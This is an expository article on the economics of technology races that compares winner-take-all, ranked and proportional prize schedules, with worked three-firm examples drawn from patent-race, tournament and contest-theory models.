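# Winner-take-all, ranked and shared prizes in technology races, and what advanced AI pays those who come second

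## What a contest is, and the prize structures a technology race can have

A technology race is a competition between firms, laboratories or governments to be the first to develop a new technology, such as a vaccine, a battery or a general-purpose AI system. Economists study such races as contests, which are competitions in which every entrant spends money or effort it cannot recover, whether or not it wins. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) describes contests as models in which agents compete for awards "by making irrevocable investments". Losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money, but a drug company that finishes its trials a month after a rival has patented the compound has spent as much on salaries and laboratories as if it had won.

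How hard entrants try depends on what they could win and what they would have left if they lost. A race can give everything to the winner, award prizes for several places, or divide the reward according to performance. People discussing AI often assume that the first developer to finish gets everything.

### The parts of a contest

Effort is whatever an entrant gives up to improve its result. In a technology race most of it is money, so we can measure effort and reward in the same unit. A firm that spends 25 on engineers and computers has an effort of 25.

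The prize schedule is the list of what first, second, third and later places earn. It is winner-take-all if first place earns everything, and it has ranked prizes if more than one place earns a fixed amount. A golf tournament that pays 60 to the winner and 40 to the runner-up has ranked prizes, and the runner-up gets 40 whether they lose by one stroke or ten. Under proportional sharing, the margin matters because entrants divide a single reward according to their shares of total performance, much as three ice-cream sellers on a beach divide the day's customers.

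Prize schedules differ in how unequal they are. In *The effect of competition in contests*, Baranski and Goel (2025) call one schedule more competitive than another with the same total if its lowest prize, the sum of its lowest two prizes, and so on up, are never larger. With three places, 100 units to hand out and nothing for last place, the most competitive schedule is 100/0/0, the least competitive is 50/50/0, and 60/40/0 lies between them. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) calls the first two simple contests, because the first *k* places split the budget equally. Fixing the last prize at zero loses no generality, because adding the same sum to every prize gives nobody a new reason to try harder.

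Economists call the rule that turns everyone's effort into chances of winning a contest success function. The simplest is the lottery contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends 25 of the 50 units wins half the time. In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins. If two firms build prototypes for a single government order, and heavier spending always makes the better prototype, a firm that spends 26 beats one that spends 25, and the loser doesn't get its 25 back.

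Many rules fall between the raffle and the auction. They differ in decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in effort or time raises the chance of winning, or the share won. One common formula calculates a firm's chance or share by raising its effort to a power *d* and dividing by the sum of all firms' efforts raised to the same power. Suppose one firm spends 11 and two rivals spend 10 each. At *d* = 1, which is the lottery contest, the leader wins 35 per cent of the time, barely more than one in three. Its chance rises to 45 per cent at *d* = 5 and 77 per cent at *d* = 20. As *d* grows without limit, the rule becomes the all-pay auction.

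Firms competing for a prize can use up its value through the effort they spend on winning it, which economists call rent dissipation. If three firms each spend 30 in pursuit of a prize worth 100, they dissipate 90 per cent of it and keep 10 between them as profit. This measure covers only the firms' accounts, and the 90 may have bought useful knowledge or just the same experiment three times over. Baranski and Goel note that in an all-pay auction between identical entrants who know one another's costs, expected payoffs are zero, so competition consumes the entire prize on average. Entry can do similar damage even where each firm spends modestly, because a newcomer to a line of research lowers the expected gains of everyone already in it and has no reason to count that loss. *On the direction of innovation* identifies this as the main inefficiency of research markets.

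### Three firms and 100 units of reward

The example from here on is three firms with the same costs and abilities competing for 100 units of reward. The race divides the reward 100/0/0, 60/40/0, or in proportion to performance.

If all three spend the same, each can expect 33⅓ under any of these arrangements, so the average reward cannot tell them apart. Differences appear once the firms' efforts differ. Let them spend 25, 15 and 10, and let effort stand for performance. Ranked prizes then need a winning rule that gives the chances of second place as well as first. The easiest way to get one is to hold the raffle twice: draw the winner, remove it, and draw the runner-up from the two that remain. (Economists did not find the extension obvious. By Azrieli and Chambers' account, Berry made the first attempt in 1993, and Clark and Riis criticised it in 1996 and put forward another.)

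| Effort | Expected reward, 100/0/0 | Expected reward, 60/40/0 | Reward in proportion to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 43.6 | 50 |
| 15 | 30 | 33.0 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 23.4 | 20 |

The second prize moves expected reward from the firm that tried hardest to the two that tried less. The winner-take-all and proportional columns show the same expected rewards, but the risk differs. Under 100/0/0, the leader has an even chance of receiving 100 or nothing, while under proportional sharing it is certain to receive 50.

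The second-place ratio is a convenient summary of any such race. It is what second place earns divided by what first place earns over a stated period. The ratio is zero for a 100/0/0 split and two-thirds for 60/40/0. Under proportional sharing, it depends on the contestants' efforts, so it is not fixed in advance. With these efforts it is 30/50, or 0.6, and it would fall if the leader pulled further ahead.

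### Four questions inside one phrase

People who call a race "winner-take-all" may mean that only first place wins a prize, that a small lead is enough to win, that the stakes are enormous, or that the competitors are dividing a fixed total. A race can have any one of these features without the others.

How many competitors can profit from a technology race depends partly on law. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a review of the economics of competition and innovation, distinguishes exclusive from non-exclusive rights to an invention. Under a perfect patent, only the first inventor profits. Without one, anyone who makes the discovery independently may use it, and the first inventor's advantage is limited to what secrecy and a head start provide. But a race can have only one prize even without a patent. In one of Gilbert's examples, two firms with the same technology would undercut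 each other until price equalled cost. The second inventor would earn nothing, so no rational firm would pay to become the second inventor, and the first would have the market to itself.

Decisiveness can vary while the prizes stay the same. Gilbert compares two models of a race between an established monopolist and a newcomer for a single patent. In Gilbert and Newbery's (1982), whoever invests most is certain to get the patent, while in Reinganum's (1983), investment only raises the probability of getting it. If the invention is so good that the old technology would no longer constrain its owner's price, the two firms have equal reason to invest in the first model. In the second, the monopolist invests less than the newcomer, because it earns profits from the old technology until the discovery is made, and success would merely replace them. A forecast therefore needs to specify how the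 race picks the winner as well as what the winner gets.

A lead in time raises the same issue. In some of the models Gilbert reviews, a firm is certain to make the discovery once its accumulated research passes a threshold. A firm that has fallen far enough behind then does best to quit, and the leader can continue as if it had no rival. If discovery is uncertain at every moment, the laggard may still win. In simulations by Doraszelski (2003), the laggard sometimes spends more than the leader, which can spend less because of the knowledge it already has.

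The size of the prizes is separate from how they are divided. A race that pays 100/0/0 and one that pays 1,000/0/0 are equally winner-take-all. In a race that pays 600/400/0, the runner-up earns four times as much as the winner of the 100/0/0 race, yet the gap between first and second is also larger, at 200 rather than 100. Competitors can therefore have good reason to hurry even when second place pays well, and high stakes don't show that second place earns nothing.

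Finally, the total may depend on what the firms do. Suppose that a monopolist will earn 100 if it wins a new patent. If a newcomer wins it, the two will compete, and the monopolist will earn 40 and the newcomer 30, for a total of 70. The monopolist would pay up to 60 for the patent, the difference between winning and losing, whereas the newcomer would pay at most 30, because it earns nothing if it loses. The same mechanism underlies Gilbert and Newbery's result that a monopolist may outbid a challenger to keep competition out. Each firm's bid depends on what it would earn after losing as well as on the winner's prize.

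### Patent races and tournaments

The winner-take-all assumption entered the formal economics of innovation largely through models of patent races. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) supposed that several identical firms each pay a sum *x* at the start for a rate of discovery *h*, the chance per year of finishing given that nobody has finished yet. The first firm to finish takes the prize and the others get nothing. Each firm's chance of winning equals its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so the race is a lottery contest with research rates as the tickets. If three firms each have a rate of 0.2 a year, each wins with probability one-third, and the first discovery takes an average of 1/0.6 years, or one year and eight months. A firm working alone at that rate would take five years on average. Baye and Hoppe (2003) linked such races to other contests in *The strategic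 equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

Write *W* for the value of the prize on the day of discovery, *a* for the combined rate of a firm's rivals and *r* for the interest rate at which it discounts the future. Loury's firm then expects a profit of

*W* × *h* / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*.

The prize is fixed, but its value at the start of the race is higher when the firms research faster, because the prize is then won sooner. With *W* = 100 and an interest rate of 10 per cent, the prize is worth 67 at the start if the combined rate of discovery is 0.2, and 86 if it is 0.6.

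Loury found that adding a rival makes each firm spend less, but the first discovery still comes sooner. For any given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its own speed reduces the others' chances. Too many firms also enter. If research becomes more productive per unit of money over some initial range of spending, a finite number of firms enter and eliminate all the profit. In finding that spending and entry are excessive, Loury set aside the possibility that an invention is worth more to society than to its inventor. If it is worth much more, the excess could shrink or disappear.

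A year later Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reworked the model under the same main title and showed that some of Loury's conclusions depend on how he specified costs. In their version a firm pays a fixed sum *F* to enter and then spends at a rate *x* for as long as the race lasts, so it expects

(*W* × *h* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*.

In Lee and Wilde's model, an additional rival makes each firm spend more, the opposite of Loury's result. A faster rival shortens the race, which reduces both the firm's expected costs and its expected reward. It also makes a slow, cheap effort less attractive, because the prize is less likely to be available later. Both models reward only first place and use the same winning rule. The opposite results come entirely from when firms pay their costs, so a claim about whether more competitors make each firm race harder needs to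 account for costs as well as prizes.

*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980), the third of the early models, also finds that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the level that is best for society. It adds that a market may produce research that is too fast yet takes too little risk.

In this literature, the assumption that only the winner receives a prize was a simplified way to represent a perfect patent. Gilbert calls perfect and perpetual protection an extreme assumption that is unrealistic for most markets, and cites several studies that found patents gave little protection in many industries.

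Most research on prize schedules came from elsewhere. In 1902, Francis Galton asked how to divide a race's purse between first and second place. He proposed rewarding each of the two in proportion to their expected lead over the third-placed runner. If speeds follow a bell curve, the ratio is about three to one, so a purse of 100 would be split roughly 75/25/0. Galton assumed that runners' speeds did not depend on the prizes, so the split could not affect their effort.

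It could in the work of Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, who wanted to explain pay inside companies. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, though nobody's skill triples in a day. They read the president's salary as a prize, which motivates everyone still competing for the post. In their basic model two workers each choose a level of skill, luck adds to or subtracts from what they produce, and the one who produces more gets *W*₁ while the other gets *W*₂. Each worker invests up to the point where

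cost of a little more skill = (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × *g*(0).

The term *g*(0) measures how likely a small improvement is to tip an even match. Prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. Prizes of 150 and 50 produce exactly as much effort as prizes of 100 and 0, and the extra 50 for each worker affects only the decision to enter. Moving from 100/0 to 60/40 cuts both the gap and the reward for a little more skill to a fifth. Luck also weakens the incentive. If it follows a bell curve, doubling its spread halves *g*(0).

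The formula fails when luck plays too small a part. If a worker could be certain of winning by doing slightly better than an equal opponent, each would keep trying to outdo the other until one preferred to give up. No fixed pair of efforts can then be an equilibrium, and the contestants are like bidders in an all-pay auction.

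## Predicting effort when one place is paid and when several are

With only two contestants, as in Lazear and Rosen's model, moving money from first place to second always weakens the incentive to try. With a third contestant, moving the money also gives contestants a reason to work for second place, since they might otherwise finish third. But it still reduces the reward for finishing first instead of second, so the two effects oppose each other.

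Economists predict effort by looking for an equilibrium, a set of efforts in which no contestant could gain by changing only its own. If the three firms in the earlier example compete for 100 units of reward split 60/40/0 instead of 100/0/0, their total effort may fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the model. Below, *V*₁ is the first prize, *V*₂ is the second, and third place earns nothing unless stated otherwise.

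### Three firms in a lottery contest

Clark and Riis (1996), in *A Multi-winner Nested Rent-Seeking Contest*, proposed the double raffle used in the previous section. Suppose one firm spends *x* and its two rivals spend *y* each. The firm comes first with probability *x* / (*x* + 2*y*). To come second, it must lose the first draw to one of its rivals and then win the second draw against the other, which happens with probability

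2*y* / (*x* + 2*y*) × *x* / (*x* + *y*).

When all three firms spend the same amount *e*, differentiating the two probabilities shows that each extra unit one firm spends raises its chance of coming first by 2/(9*e*) and its chance of coming second by only 1/(18*e*). If the firm outspends its rivals by a tenth, for example, its chance of first place goes from 33.3 to 35.5 per cent, while its chance of second place goes from 33.3 to 33.8 per cent. The chance of second place rises less because the extra spending turns nearly as many second places into firsts as it turns third places into seconds.

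In equilibrium, the last unit a firm spends brings in exactly one unit of expected reward:

*V*₁ × 2/(9*e*) + *V*₂ × 1/(18*e*) = 1, so *e* = (2/9)*V*₁ + (1/18)*V*₂.

Under 100/0/0 each firm spends 22.2, for a total of 66.7. Under 60/40/0 each spends 13.3 + 2.2 = 15.6, for a total of 46.7. Each unit of prize moved from first place to second reduces total effort by half a unit. Each firm still expects a reward of 33.3, so its expected profit rises from 11.1 to 17.8.

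The loss of effort shrinks as the field grows. With *n* identical firms, total effort is

*V*₁ × (1 − 1/*n*) + *V*₂ × (1 − 1/*n* − 1/(*n* − 1)),

which for ten firms gives 90 under 100/0/0 and 85.6 under 60/40/0. Clark and Riis showed that in their multi-winner contest spending uses up the whole value of the prizes as the number of players becomes large. A crowded lottery contest therefore draws out almost the same effort however the organiser divides the money among the top few places.

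A more decisive winning rule raises effort under both schedules. If the rule raises each firm's effort to the power 1.5, both totals rise by half, to 100 and 70. Firms in the winner-take-all race then spend everything they expect to win. If the rule were any more decisive, the same fixed effort by every firm would cost each more than it earned, and they would have to behave like bidders in an all-pay auction.

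### Three firms in an all-pay auction

As with Lazear and Rosen's workers when luck is slight, no fixed efforts are an equilibrium here, so each firm picks its effort at random from a range. Let *t* be the probability that a given effort beats any one rival. It beats both rivals with probability *t*² and exactly one with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), so its expected reward is

*R*(*t*) = *V*₁*t*² + 2*V*₂*t*(1 − *t*).

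A firm is willing to choose its effort at random only if every effort in the range gives the same expected profit. The lowest effort in the range is zero, and a firm that makes no effort comes last and earns nothing, so expected profit is zero across the range. Each effort must therefore cost exactly its expected prize, *R*(*t*).

Suppose first that costs are linear, so each unit of effort costs one unit of money. Effort is then *R*(*t*) itself, or 100*t*² under 100/0/0 and 80*t* − 20*t*² under 60/40/0. Before a firm draws its effort, *t* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the averages of *t*² and 2*t*(1 − *t*) are both one-third. Average effort is therefore (*V*₁ + *V*₂)/3, or 33.3 per firm, so the expected total is 100 under both schedules. As Baranski and Goel recount, Barut and Kovenock proved in 1998 that identical contestants with linear costs make the same expected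 effort however a budget is divided, as long as last place gets nothing.

The second prize leaves total effort unchanged but changes the distribution of effort. A firm's median effort rises from 25 to 35, while the top of its range falls from 100 to 60. On average, the best of the three efforts falls from 60 to 48. The best effort matters as well as the total to anyone who cares how soon the first firm finishes.

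### When each extra unit of effort costs more

Costs are convex when each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, as when a laboratory has hired the best available engineers and must pay more for the next ones. Suppose an effort of *x* costs *x*². The reasoning about profits is unchanged, so a firm still spends *R*(*t*), which now buys an effort of √*R*(*t*).

Under 100/0/0 effort is 10*t*, which averages 5 per firm and 15.0 in total. Under 60/40/0 it is √(80*t* − 20*t*²), which averages 5.49 per firm and about 16.5 in total. An equal split, 50/50/0, raises the total to 16.7. Total cost is 100 in every case, but a second prize spreads it more evenly over the efforts a firm might choose, and when costs are convex, a more even spread produces more effort. For example, spending 50 on each of two attempts yields 14.1 units of effort in total, compared with 10 from spending 100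 on one and nothing on the other.

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proved that more unequal prizes always discourage effort when contestants are all alike and have convex costs. For a fixed budget, the best schedule is an equal prize for everyone except the contestant who comes last. They concluded that softer grading curves and gentler promotion systems can reduce inequality and raise output together. With concave costs, where each extra unit of effort is easier than the one before, the result reverses and a single first prize is best.

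Fang and colleagues also found that adding contestants discourages effort. In the example with squared costs and a single prize, a fourth firm would cut each firm's average effort from 5 to 4, though total effort would rise from 15 to 16. With three firms, changing the prize split from 100/0/0 to 60/40/0 raises total effort by a tenth but lowers the expected best effort from 7.5 to 6.9.

Convex costs do not have the same effect in a lottery contest. If effort costs *x*² there, the equilibrium condition becomes 2*e*² = (2/9)*V*₁ + (1/18)*V*₂, and adding the second prize lowers total effort from 10.0 to 8.4. Each firm in the lottery chooses a single level of effort rather than randomizing, so there is no variation in its spending for a second prize to reduce. Whether a second prize raises effort then depends on the kind of luck involved.

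### The shape of luck

Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, extended Lazear and Rosen's model to any number of identical contestants and asked how to divide a fixed budget so as to get the most effort. They assume that contestants care only about expected profit, that costs are convex, and that luck is spread widely enough for everyone to settle on a definite level of effort. With three contestants, each tries up to the point where

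cost of a little more effort = *b*₁*V*₁ + *b*₂*V*₂.

The weights *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure how much a little more effort raises the chances of first and second place, and they depend only on the distribution of luck. In the symmetric equilibrium everyone tries equally hard, so luck alone determines the order of finish. Extra effort matters most at the rank where luck tends to leave contestants closest together, and the organiser should divide the prize money so that this rank is worth competing for.

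Drugov and Ryvkin's condition concerns the hazard rate of luck, which measures how densely the draws that reach at least a given level are packed just above it. If the hazard rate rises with the level, as it does for the bell curve, very lucky contestants are still close to one another, so competition is tightest at the top and a single first prize gets the most effort. The hazard rate falls as the level rises for power laws, under which extreme values are fairly common. The luckiest contestant is then usually so far ahead that a little more effort by anyone else would make no difference, and the organiser does best to pay everyone except the contestant in last place.

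For three contestants, the ratio of the two weights is enough to predict the effect of moving from 100/0/0 to 60/40/0.

| Distribution of luck | *b*₂ divided by *b*₁ | Change in the incentive to try |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, or any symmetric distribution | 0 | −40% |
| Gumbel, which underlies the lottery contest | 1/4 | −30% |
| Exponential, with a constant hazard rate | 1 | none |
| Power law in which the chance of exceeding a level halves when the level doubles | 2 | +40% |

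In this model, if costs rise with the square of effort, effort changes by the same percentages. The Gumbel distribution resembles a lopsided bell curve. With three contestants, its weights are 2/9 and 1/18, as in the double raffle. Schweinzer and Segev had already shown in 2012 that a single prize maximises effort in Tullock contests, which include the lottery contest. Drugov and Ryvkin place that result within a wider class, since the Gumbel hazard rate rises throughout.

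The zero in the first row means that with three contestants and symmetric luck, money paid for second place buys no effort, because an extra unit of effort is just as likely to lift a contestant out of second place as into it. In larger fields with symmetric luck, it can make sense to pay several places, but always fewer than half of them, so a single prize remains best for up to four contestants.

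Many heavy-tailed distributions fall between the two extremes because their hazard rate rises and then falls. For these, the best number of prizes grows with the number of contestants. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples with ten contestants, it is equally good to split the prize money evenly among the top four or the top five. With a somewhat lighter tail, the best number is three.

Drugov and Ryvkin list the sale of creative and innovative products as a setting where fluctuations have heavy tails. But skewed revenues alone are weak evidence that a technology race belongs in the last row, because they may arise from the market paying first place so much more than second, even if luck in the laboratory roughly follows a bell curve. A forecaster needs evidence of how much results vary among teams with similar resources, measured before the market rewards any of them.

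### Ability that only the firm itself knows

The models so far assume that every firm knows its rivals are identical to it. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) drops this assumption. Each contestant privately knows its own ability, and higher ability lowers the cost of a given effort. Contestants draw their abilities independently from one distribution, which everyone knows, and the highest effort wins. If costs are linear or concave, an organiser who wants the greatest total effort should put the whole budget into a single first prize, whatever the distribution of abilities. Several prizes may be better if costs are convex.

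The 2000 version of Moldovanu and Sela's article works through a case with three contestants whose cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. For 100 units of reward, their formulas give the following efforts.

| Cost per unit of effort | Effort under 100/0/0 | Effort under 60/40/0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the ablest possible firm) | 154.5 | 80.0 |
| 0.75 | 30.1 | 40.0 |
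| 0.90 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Expected total of the three firms | 136.4 | 120.0 |

The second prize encourages firms of middling and low ability, which are more likely to come second than first. But it reduces the effort of the most able firms by more than it raises the effort of the others. The first prize, which the most able firms expected to win, is now smaller, and they lose less by coming second. In this example, the most able firm would try less hard even if an outsider added a second prize and left the first unchanged.

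When costs rise with the square of effort, Moldovanu and Sela find that the best split in the same example is about 63/37. By their formulas, 60/40/0 raises expected total effort by only about 4 per cent over a single prize, compared with 10 per cent when the three firms were identical. They also find that the organiser could not do as well by charging an entry fee to keep weak contestants out, because with a single prize the best fee in their example was zero, and two prizes still gave more effort.

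These results did not cover the case between contestants who know everything about each other and contestants whose abilities can take any value in a range. In this intermediate case, each contestant is one of a few possible types. A survey by Sisak had conjectured that several prizes might be best there, even with linear costs. Baranski and Goel showed that the conjecture fails, at least when all contestants draw their types from the same distribution. With linear costs and two or more possible types, a single first prize produces more effort than any other prize schedule. A single prize is also best if costs are concave.

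How much better a single prize is depends on how far apart the firms' possible costs are. Suppose each of the three firms has an even chance of a unit cost of 1 or of 0.95. Their formula then gives an expected total of 102.6 under 100/0/0 and 101.1 under 60/40/0, a difference hardly anyone would notice in practice. If the lower cost is 0.5 instead, the totals are 150 and 120. The result for identical firms with linear costs is thus sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, since slight uncertainty about ability favours a single prize while slightly convex costs favour sharing.

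Baranski and Goel's theorem concerns money moved to first place, but moving money between lower places can have the opposite effect. With four firms, two possible types and linear costs, moving money from third place to second raises effort only if the chance that a firm is the high-cost type is no more than two-thirds. If high-cost firms are more common than that, the change discourages more effort than it encourages.

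### Contestants who hate to lose

Most people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, studied contestants who compare the prize they receive with those they might have received. If a contestant wins a higher prize with probability *P* and otherwise gets a prize that is smaller by *d*, the prospect of disappointment reduces the value of competing by

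θ × *P* × (1 − *P*) × *d*,

where θ measures the strength of the aversion. The term is largest when the outcome is an even bet, and it grows with the gap between the prizes.

Even mild loss aversion makes expected total effort depend on how the prize is split, whereas Barut and Kovenock found equal totals for identical contestants with linear costs. With three contestants and θ = 0.5, expected total effort is 80 under 100/0/0, 88 under 60/40/0 and 90 under 50/50/0. All three totals are below 100 because contestants reduce their effort to limit disappointment.

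Ryvkin and Wu then supposed that the organiser knows only that costs are convex or linear and that effort is not too unproductive. The organiser wants the prize schedule that produces the most effort under the least favourable cost function. That schedule pays everyone the same except the contestant who comes last. When θ is at most 1, last place should receive nothing. Above 1, a contestant with a poor chance would prefer a small certain prize to the gamble, so the organiser should pay last place something too. At θ = 2, the best schedule for three contestants is roughly 47.4/47.4/5.3, and each enters with a probability of only 87 per cent, because paying enough to bring everybody in would leave too little to compete for.

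The guarantee is somewhat optimistic because Ryvkin and Wu assume that contestants reach the most productive equilibrium each prize schedule allows, and under strong loss aversion there may be several. Their examples are sales contests, promotions, and awards for teaching and research, in which individuals compete. A company's decisions also depend on its shareholders and board, not only on how one person feels about losing, so the theorem applies more directly to bonuses inside a laboratory than to a race between laboratories.

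### When one firm is far ahead

In all these models the firms start level, or at least with the same odds. But suppose one of the three is so far ahead that it will finish first whatever the others do. Under 100/0/0 the other two can't win anything, so they spend nothing, while under 60/40/0 they can compete with each other for the 40. In a lottery contest between two equal firms, each spends a quarter of the prize, so here each spends 10, and the second prize raises their total effort from zero to 20.

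Real leaders are rarely that secure. To find how large a lead is needed, suppose each unit of the leader's money buys more than one ticket in the double raffle, while each unit of a rival's money buys one. Solving the leader's and the rivals' equilibrium conditions together gives the totals below.

| Tickets per unit of the leader's money | Total spending under 100/0/0 | Total spending under 60/40/0 |
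|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 44.2 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 32.8 |

A second prize still reduces spending when the leader is twice as productive as its rivals. It raises spending slightly when the leader is four times as productive, and almost doubles it when the leader is ten times as productive.

The extra money comes entirely from the weaker firms. When the leader has a tenfold advantage, adding a second prize cuts its spending from 8.6 to 6.8 and raises its rivals' from 9.1 to 26.0. But each unit the leader spends buys ten times as many tickets, so the total number of tickets, which represents research done, falls slightly, from 95 to 94. The second prize would therefore suit a government that wanted more firms to stay in the field, but it would not bring the technology sooner.

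Results on prizes for unequal contestants are harder to sum up, because the equilibria are hard to calculate. Baranski and Goel list Cohen and Sela among those who found that several prizes can be best when contestants know one another's abilities. Such results led Sisak to the conjecture that Baranski and Goel later refuted for private abilities. Their refutation does not cover contestants who draw their abilities from different distributions, such as a known favourite and two known outsiders.

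*Effort-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2015) avoids the difficulty by studying very large contests, where the equilibrium is close to a simple rule that gives better prizes to abler contestants. The method allows for contestants whose differences are publicly known, and the best set of prizes again depends on the curvature of costs. With linear or concave costs, the organiser should award only prizes of the highest permitted value, and as that value rises, the number of prizes falls to one. With convex costs, or contestants who dislike risk, the organiser should award many prizes of different sizes. In a large field with linear costs, inequality among contestants is therefore not by itself a reason to pay lower places. Almost every contestant has a close rival to beat, so there is no isolated leader who makes first place hopeless for everyone else.

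The falling totals in the winner-take-all column above illustrate the discouragement effect, the idea that unequal contestants try less than equal ones. Policies to level the field are often based on this idea. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found that the effect has no robust theoretical basis in contests where everyone chooses effort once. In one broad class of standard models, inequality may raise or lower total effort. The totals in the table come from one winning rule and one kind of advantage, so forecasters should recalculate them for a different race.

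### Finding the predicted direction

It is best to start with how much luck affects the outcome. When luck matters a lot and evenly matched firms settle on definite levels of effort, the distribution of luck determines whether paying more places raises or lowers effort, and convex costs change only the size of the effect. The rows on costs and information apply when luck matters little and the firm that makes the greater effort nearly always wins. The right-hand column gives the predicted change in total effort, which may differ from the change in the highest effort by any one firm.

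| Question | Answer | Moving money from first place to second |
|---|---|---|
| How much luck is there, and of what kind? | Much, with extreme luck rare, as in a lottery contest | Lowers effort |
| | Much, with extreme luck common, as in a power law | Raises effort |
| | Little | See costs and information |
| How do costs grow, if the firms are alike and know it? | Each unit costs the same | No change, or a rise if contestants are loss-averse |
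| | Each unit costs more than the last | Raises effort |
| | Each unit costs less than the last | Lowers effort |
| What if each firm's ability is private? | Costs linear or concave | Lowers effort |
| | Costs convex | May raise effort, if the curvature is strong enough |
| What if some firms are openly stronger? | Few firms, with a modest leader, in a lottery contest | Lowers spending |
| | Few firms, with a leader almost certain to win, in a lottery contest | Raises spending, mostly by the weaker firms |
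| | A large field, with little luck | Lowers effort if costs are linear or concave; sharing raises it if they are convex |

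## Predicting effort when the reward is shared in proportion to performance

Firms compete less hard for shares of a reward than for a single prize awarded through an all-pay auction, but no less hard than for one awarded through a lottery contest.

### A share of the reward and a chance of winning it

Suppose that the three firms divide 100 units of reward according to their spending. If they spend *X* in total, a firm that spends *x* makes a profit of

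100 × *x*/*X* − *x*.

In the lottery contest, the firm wins all 100 with probability *x*/*X*, so the same expression gives its expected profit. A firm that is indifferent to risk cares only about expected profit, so it spends the same under both rules. Each of the three firms spends 22.2 under sharing, for a total of 66.7, as in the lottery contest with a single prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that the same formula can represent either a contestant's probability of winning or its share of the prize.

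The all-pay auction also gives everything to one firm, and there the three firms spend 100 in total on average. Total effort is a third lower under proportional sharing, and equally low in the lottery contest, which has no sharing. Effort is lower because both rules are less decisive than the auction, not because the reward is shared. If all three firms spend 22.2 and one of them then spends 1 per cent more, its expected reward rises by about 0.2 units under sharing or in the lottery. In the auction, the same increase would raise its chance of winning from one in three to certainty.

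### How decisiveness changes effort

The formula introduced earlier raises each firm's effort to the power *d* and divides by the sum for all firms. It can give shares as well as chances. With *N* identical firms and a reward of *V*, each firm's equilibrium effort is

*e* = *dV*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

For three firms and 100 units of reward, the results are as follows.

| Decisiveness *d* | Share, or chance of winning, of a firm that outspends both rivals by a tenth | Effort per firm | Total effort |
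|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.4% | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 35.5% | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 1.5 | 36.6% | 33.3 | 100 |
| 3 | 40.0% | Varies at random, averaging 33.3 | 100 on average |

Small changes in the second column go with large changes in effort. Raising *d* from 0.5 to 1.5 gives the firm that spends a tenth more only about two extra percentage points, but triples the firms' total spending.

The formula assumes that firms are indifferent to risk, that each unit of effort costs the same and that the reward is fixed. It also stops working when *d* exceeds *N*/(*N* − 1), which is 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. At the limit, as in the earlier example with an exponent of 1.5, the firms spend the entire reward. Above it, the formula doesn't describe an equilibrium. For three firms and *d* = 3, it gives a total effort of 200 for a reward of 100, but in a true equilibrium firms never expect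 to spend more than the reward. The model therefore didn't need the changes that a large literature, recounted in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, made to try to remove this apparent overspending.

In an equilibrium above the limit, firms choose their effort at random. *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2015) showed that two identical firms would choose among separate levels of spending and never use the amounts in between, unlike bidders in an all-pay auction. Ewerhart calculated that with a reward of 100 and *d* = 2.5, each firm spends 55.6 about 89 per cent of the time, about 7 another 9 per cent of the time, and less the rest of the time. Spending 30 would be too little against a rival spending 55.6 and more than necessary against one spending 7. Total spending averages 100, but about 79 per cent of the time both firms choose the highest level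 and together spend 111, which is more than the reward and might look like a miscalculation to someone who saw only one race.

Below the limit, firms use up the same fraction of the reward, *d*(*N* − 1)/*N*, whatever its size. But in one of Azrieli and Chambers' examples, the fraction used up grows in proportion to the size of each prize. In that example there are very many contestants, performance is effort plus luck, and costs rise with the square of effort.

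### When shares and lotteries stop being equivalent

The equivalence requires firms to value rewards in proportion to their size. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018), in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests*, write *u*(*z*, *x*) for the value a contestant places on receiving *z* after an effort of *x*. If *p* is its chance or share, a winner-take-all contest is worth

*p* × *u*(*V*, *x*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(0, *x*),

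whereas a share of the reward is worth *u*(*pV*, *x*). The two are equal if *u* is simply the reward minus a cost of effort, even if that cost is convex. With most other preferences they differ.

Risk aversion is the obvious example, but it can favour either rule. Suppose first that each firm cares about its net profit, has an aversion to risk that doesn't vary with its wealth, and would accept 38 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. It then spends 17.8 in the lottery contest, because it must pay for its effort whether or not it wins. Under sharing there is no gamble, so it still spends 22.2.

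Now suppose that effort is a separate burden and that the value of a reward rises with its square root. A reward of 100 is worth 100 units of effort, but a third of it is worth 57.7. Each firm still puts in 22.2 units in the lottery, where it can receive only 100 or nothing. Under sharing it puts in 19.2, because a firm that already has a third of the reward gains less from a little more. With four firms, the two rules produce equal effort. With five or more, sharing produces more effort because each firm's share is small enough that a slight increase is worth a lot.

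Anyone who claims that sharing reduces effort in a race because firms dislike risk needs to specify what firms dislike. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, found more effort in lotteries than under sharing in the laboratory, although their model, which assumes contestants are indifferent to risk, predicts no difference.

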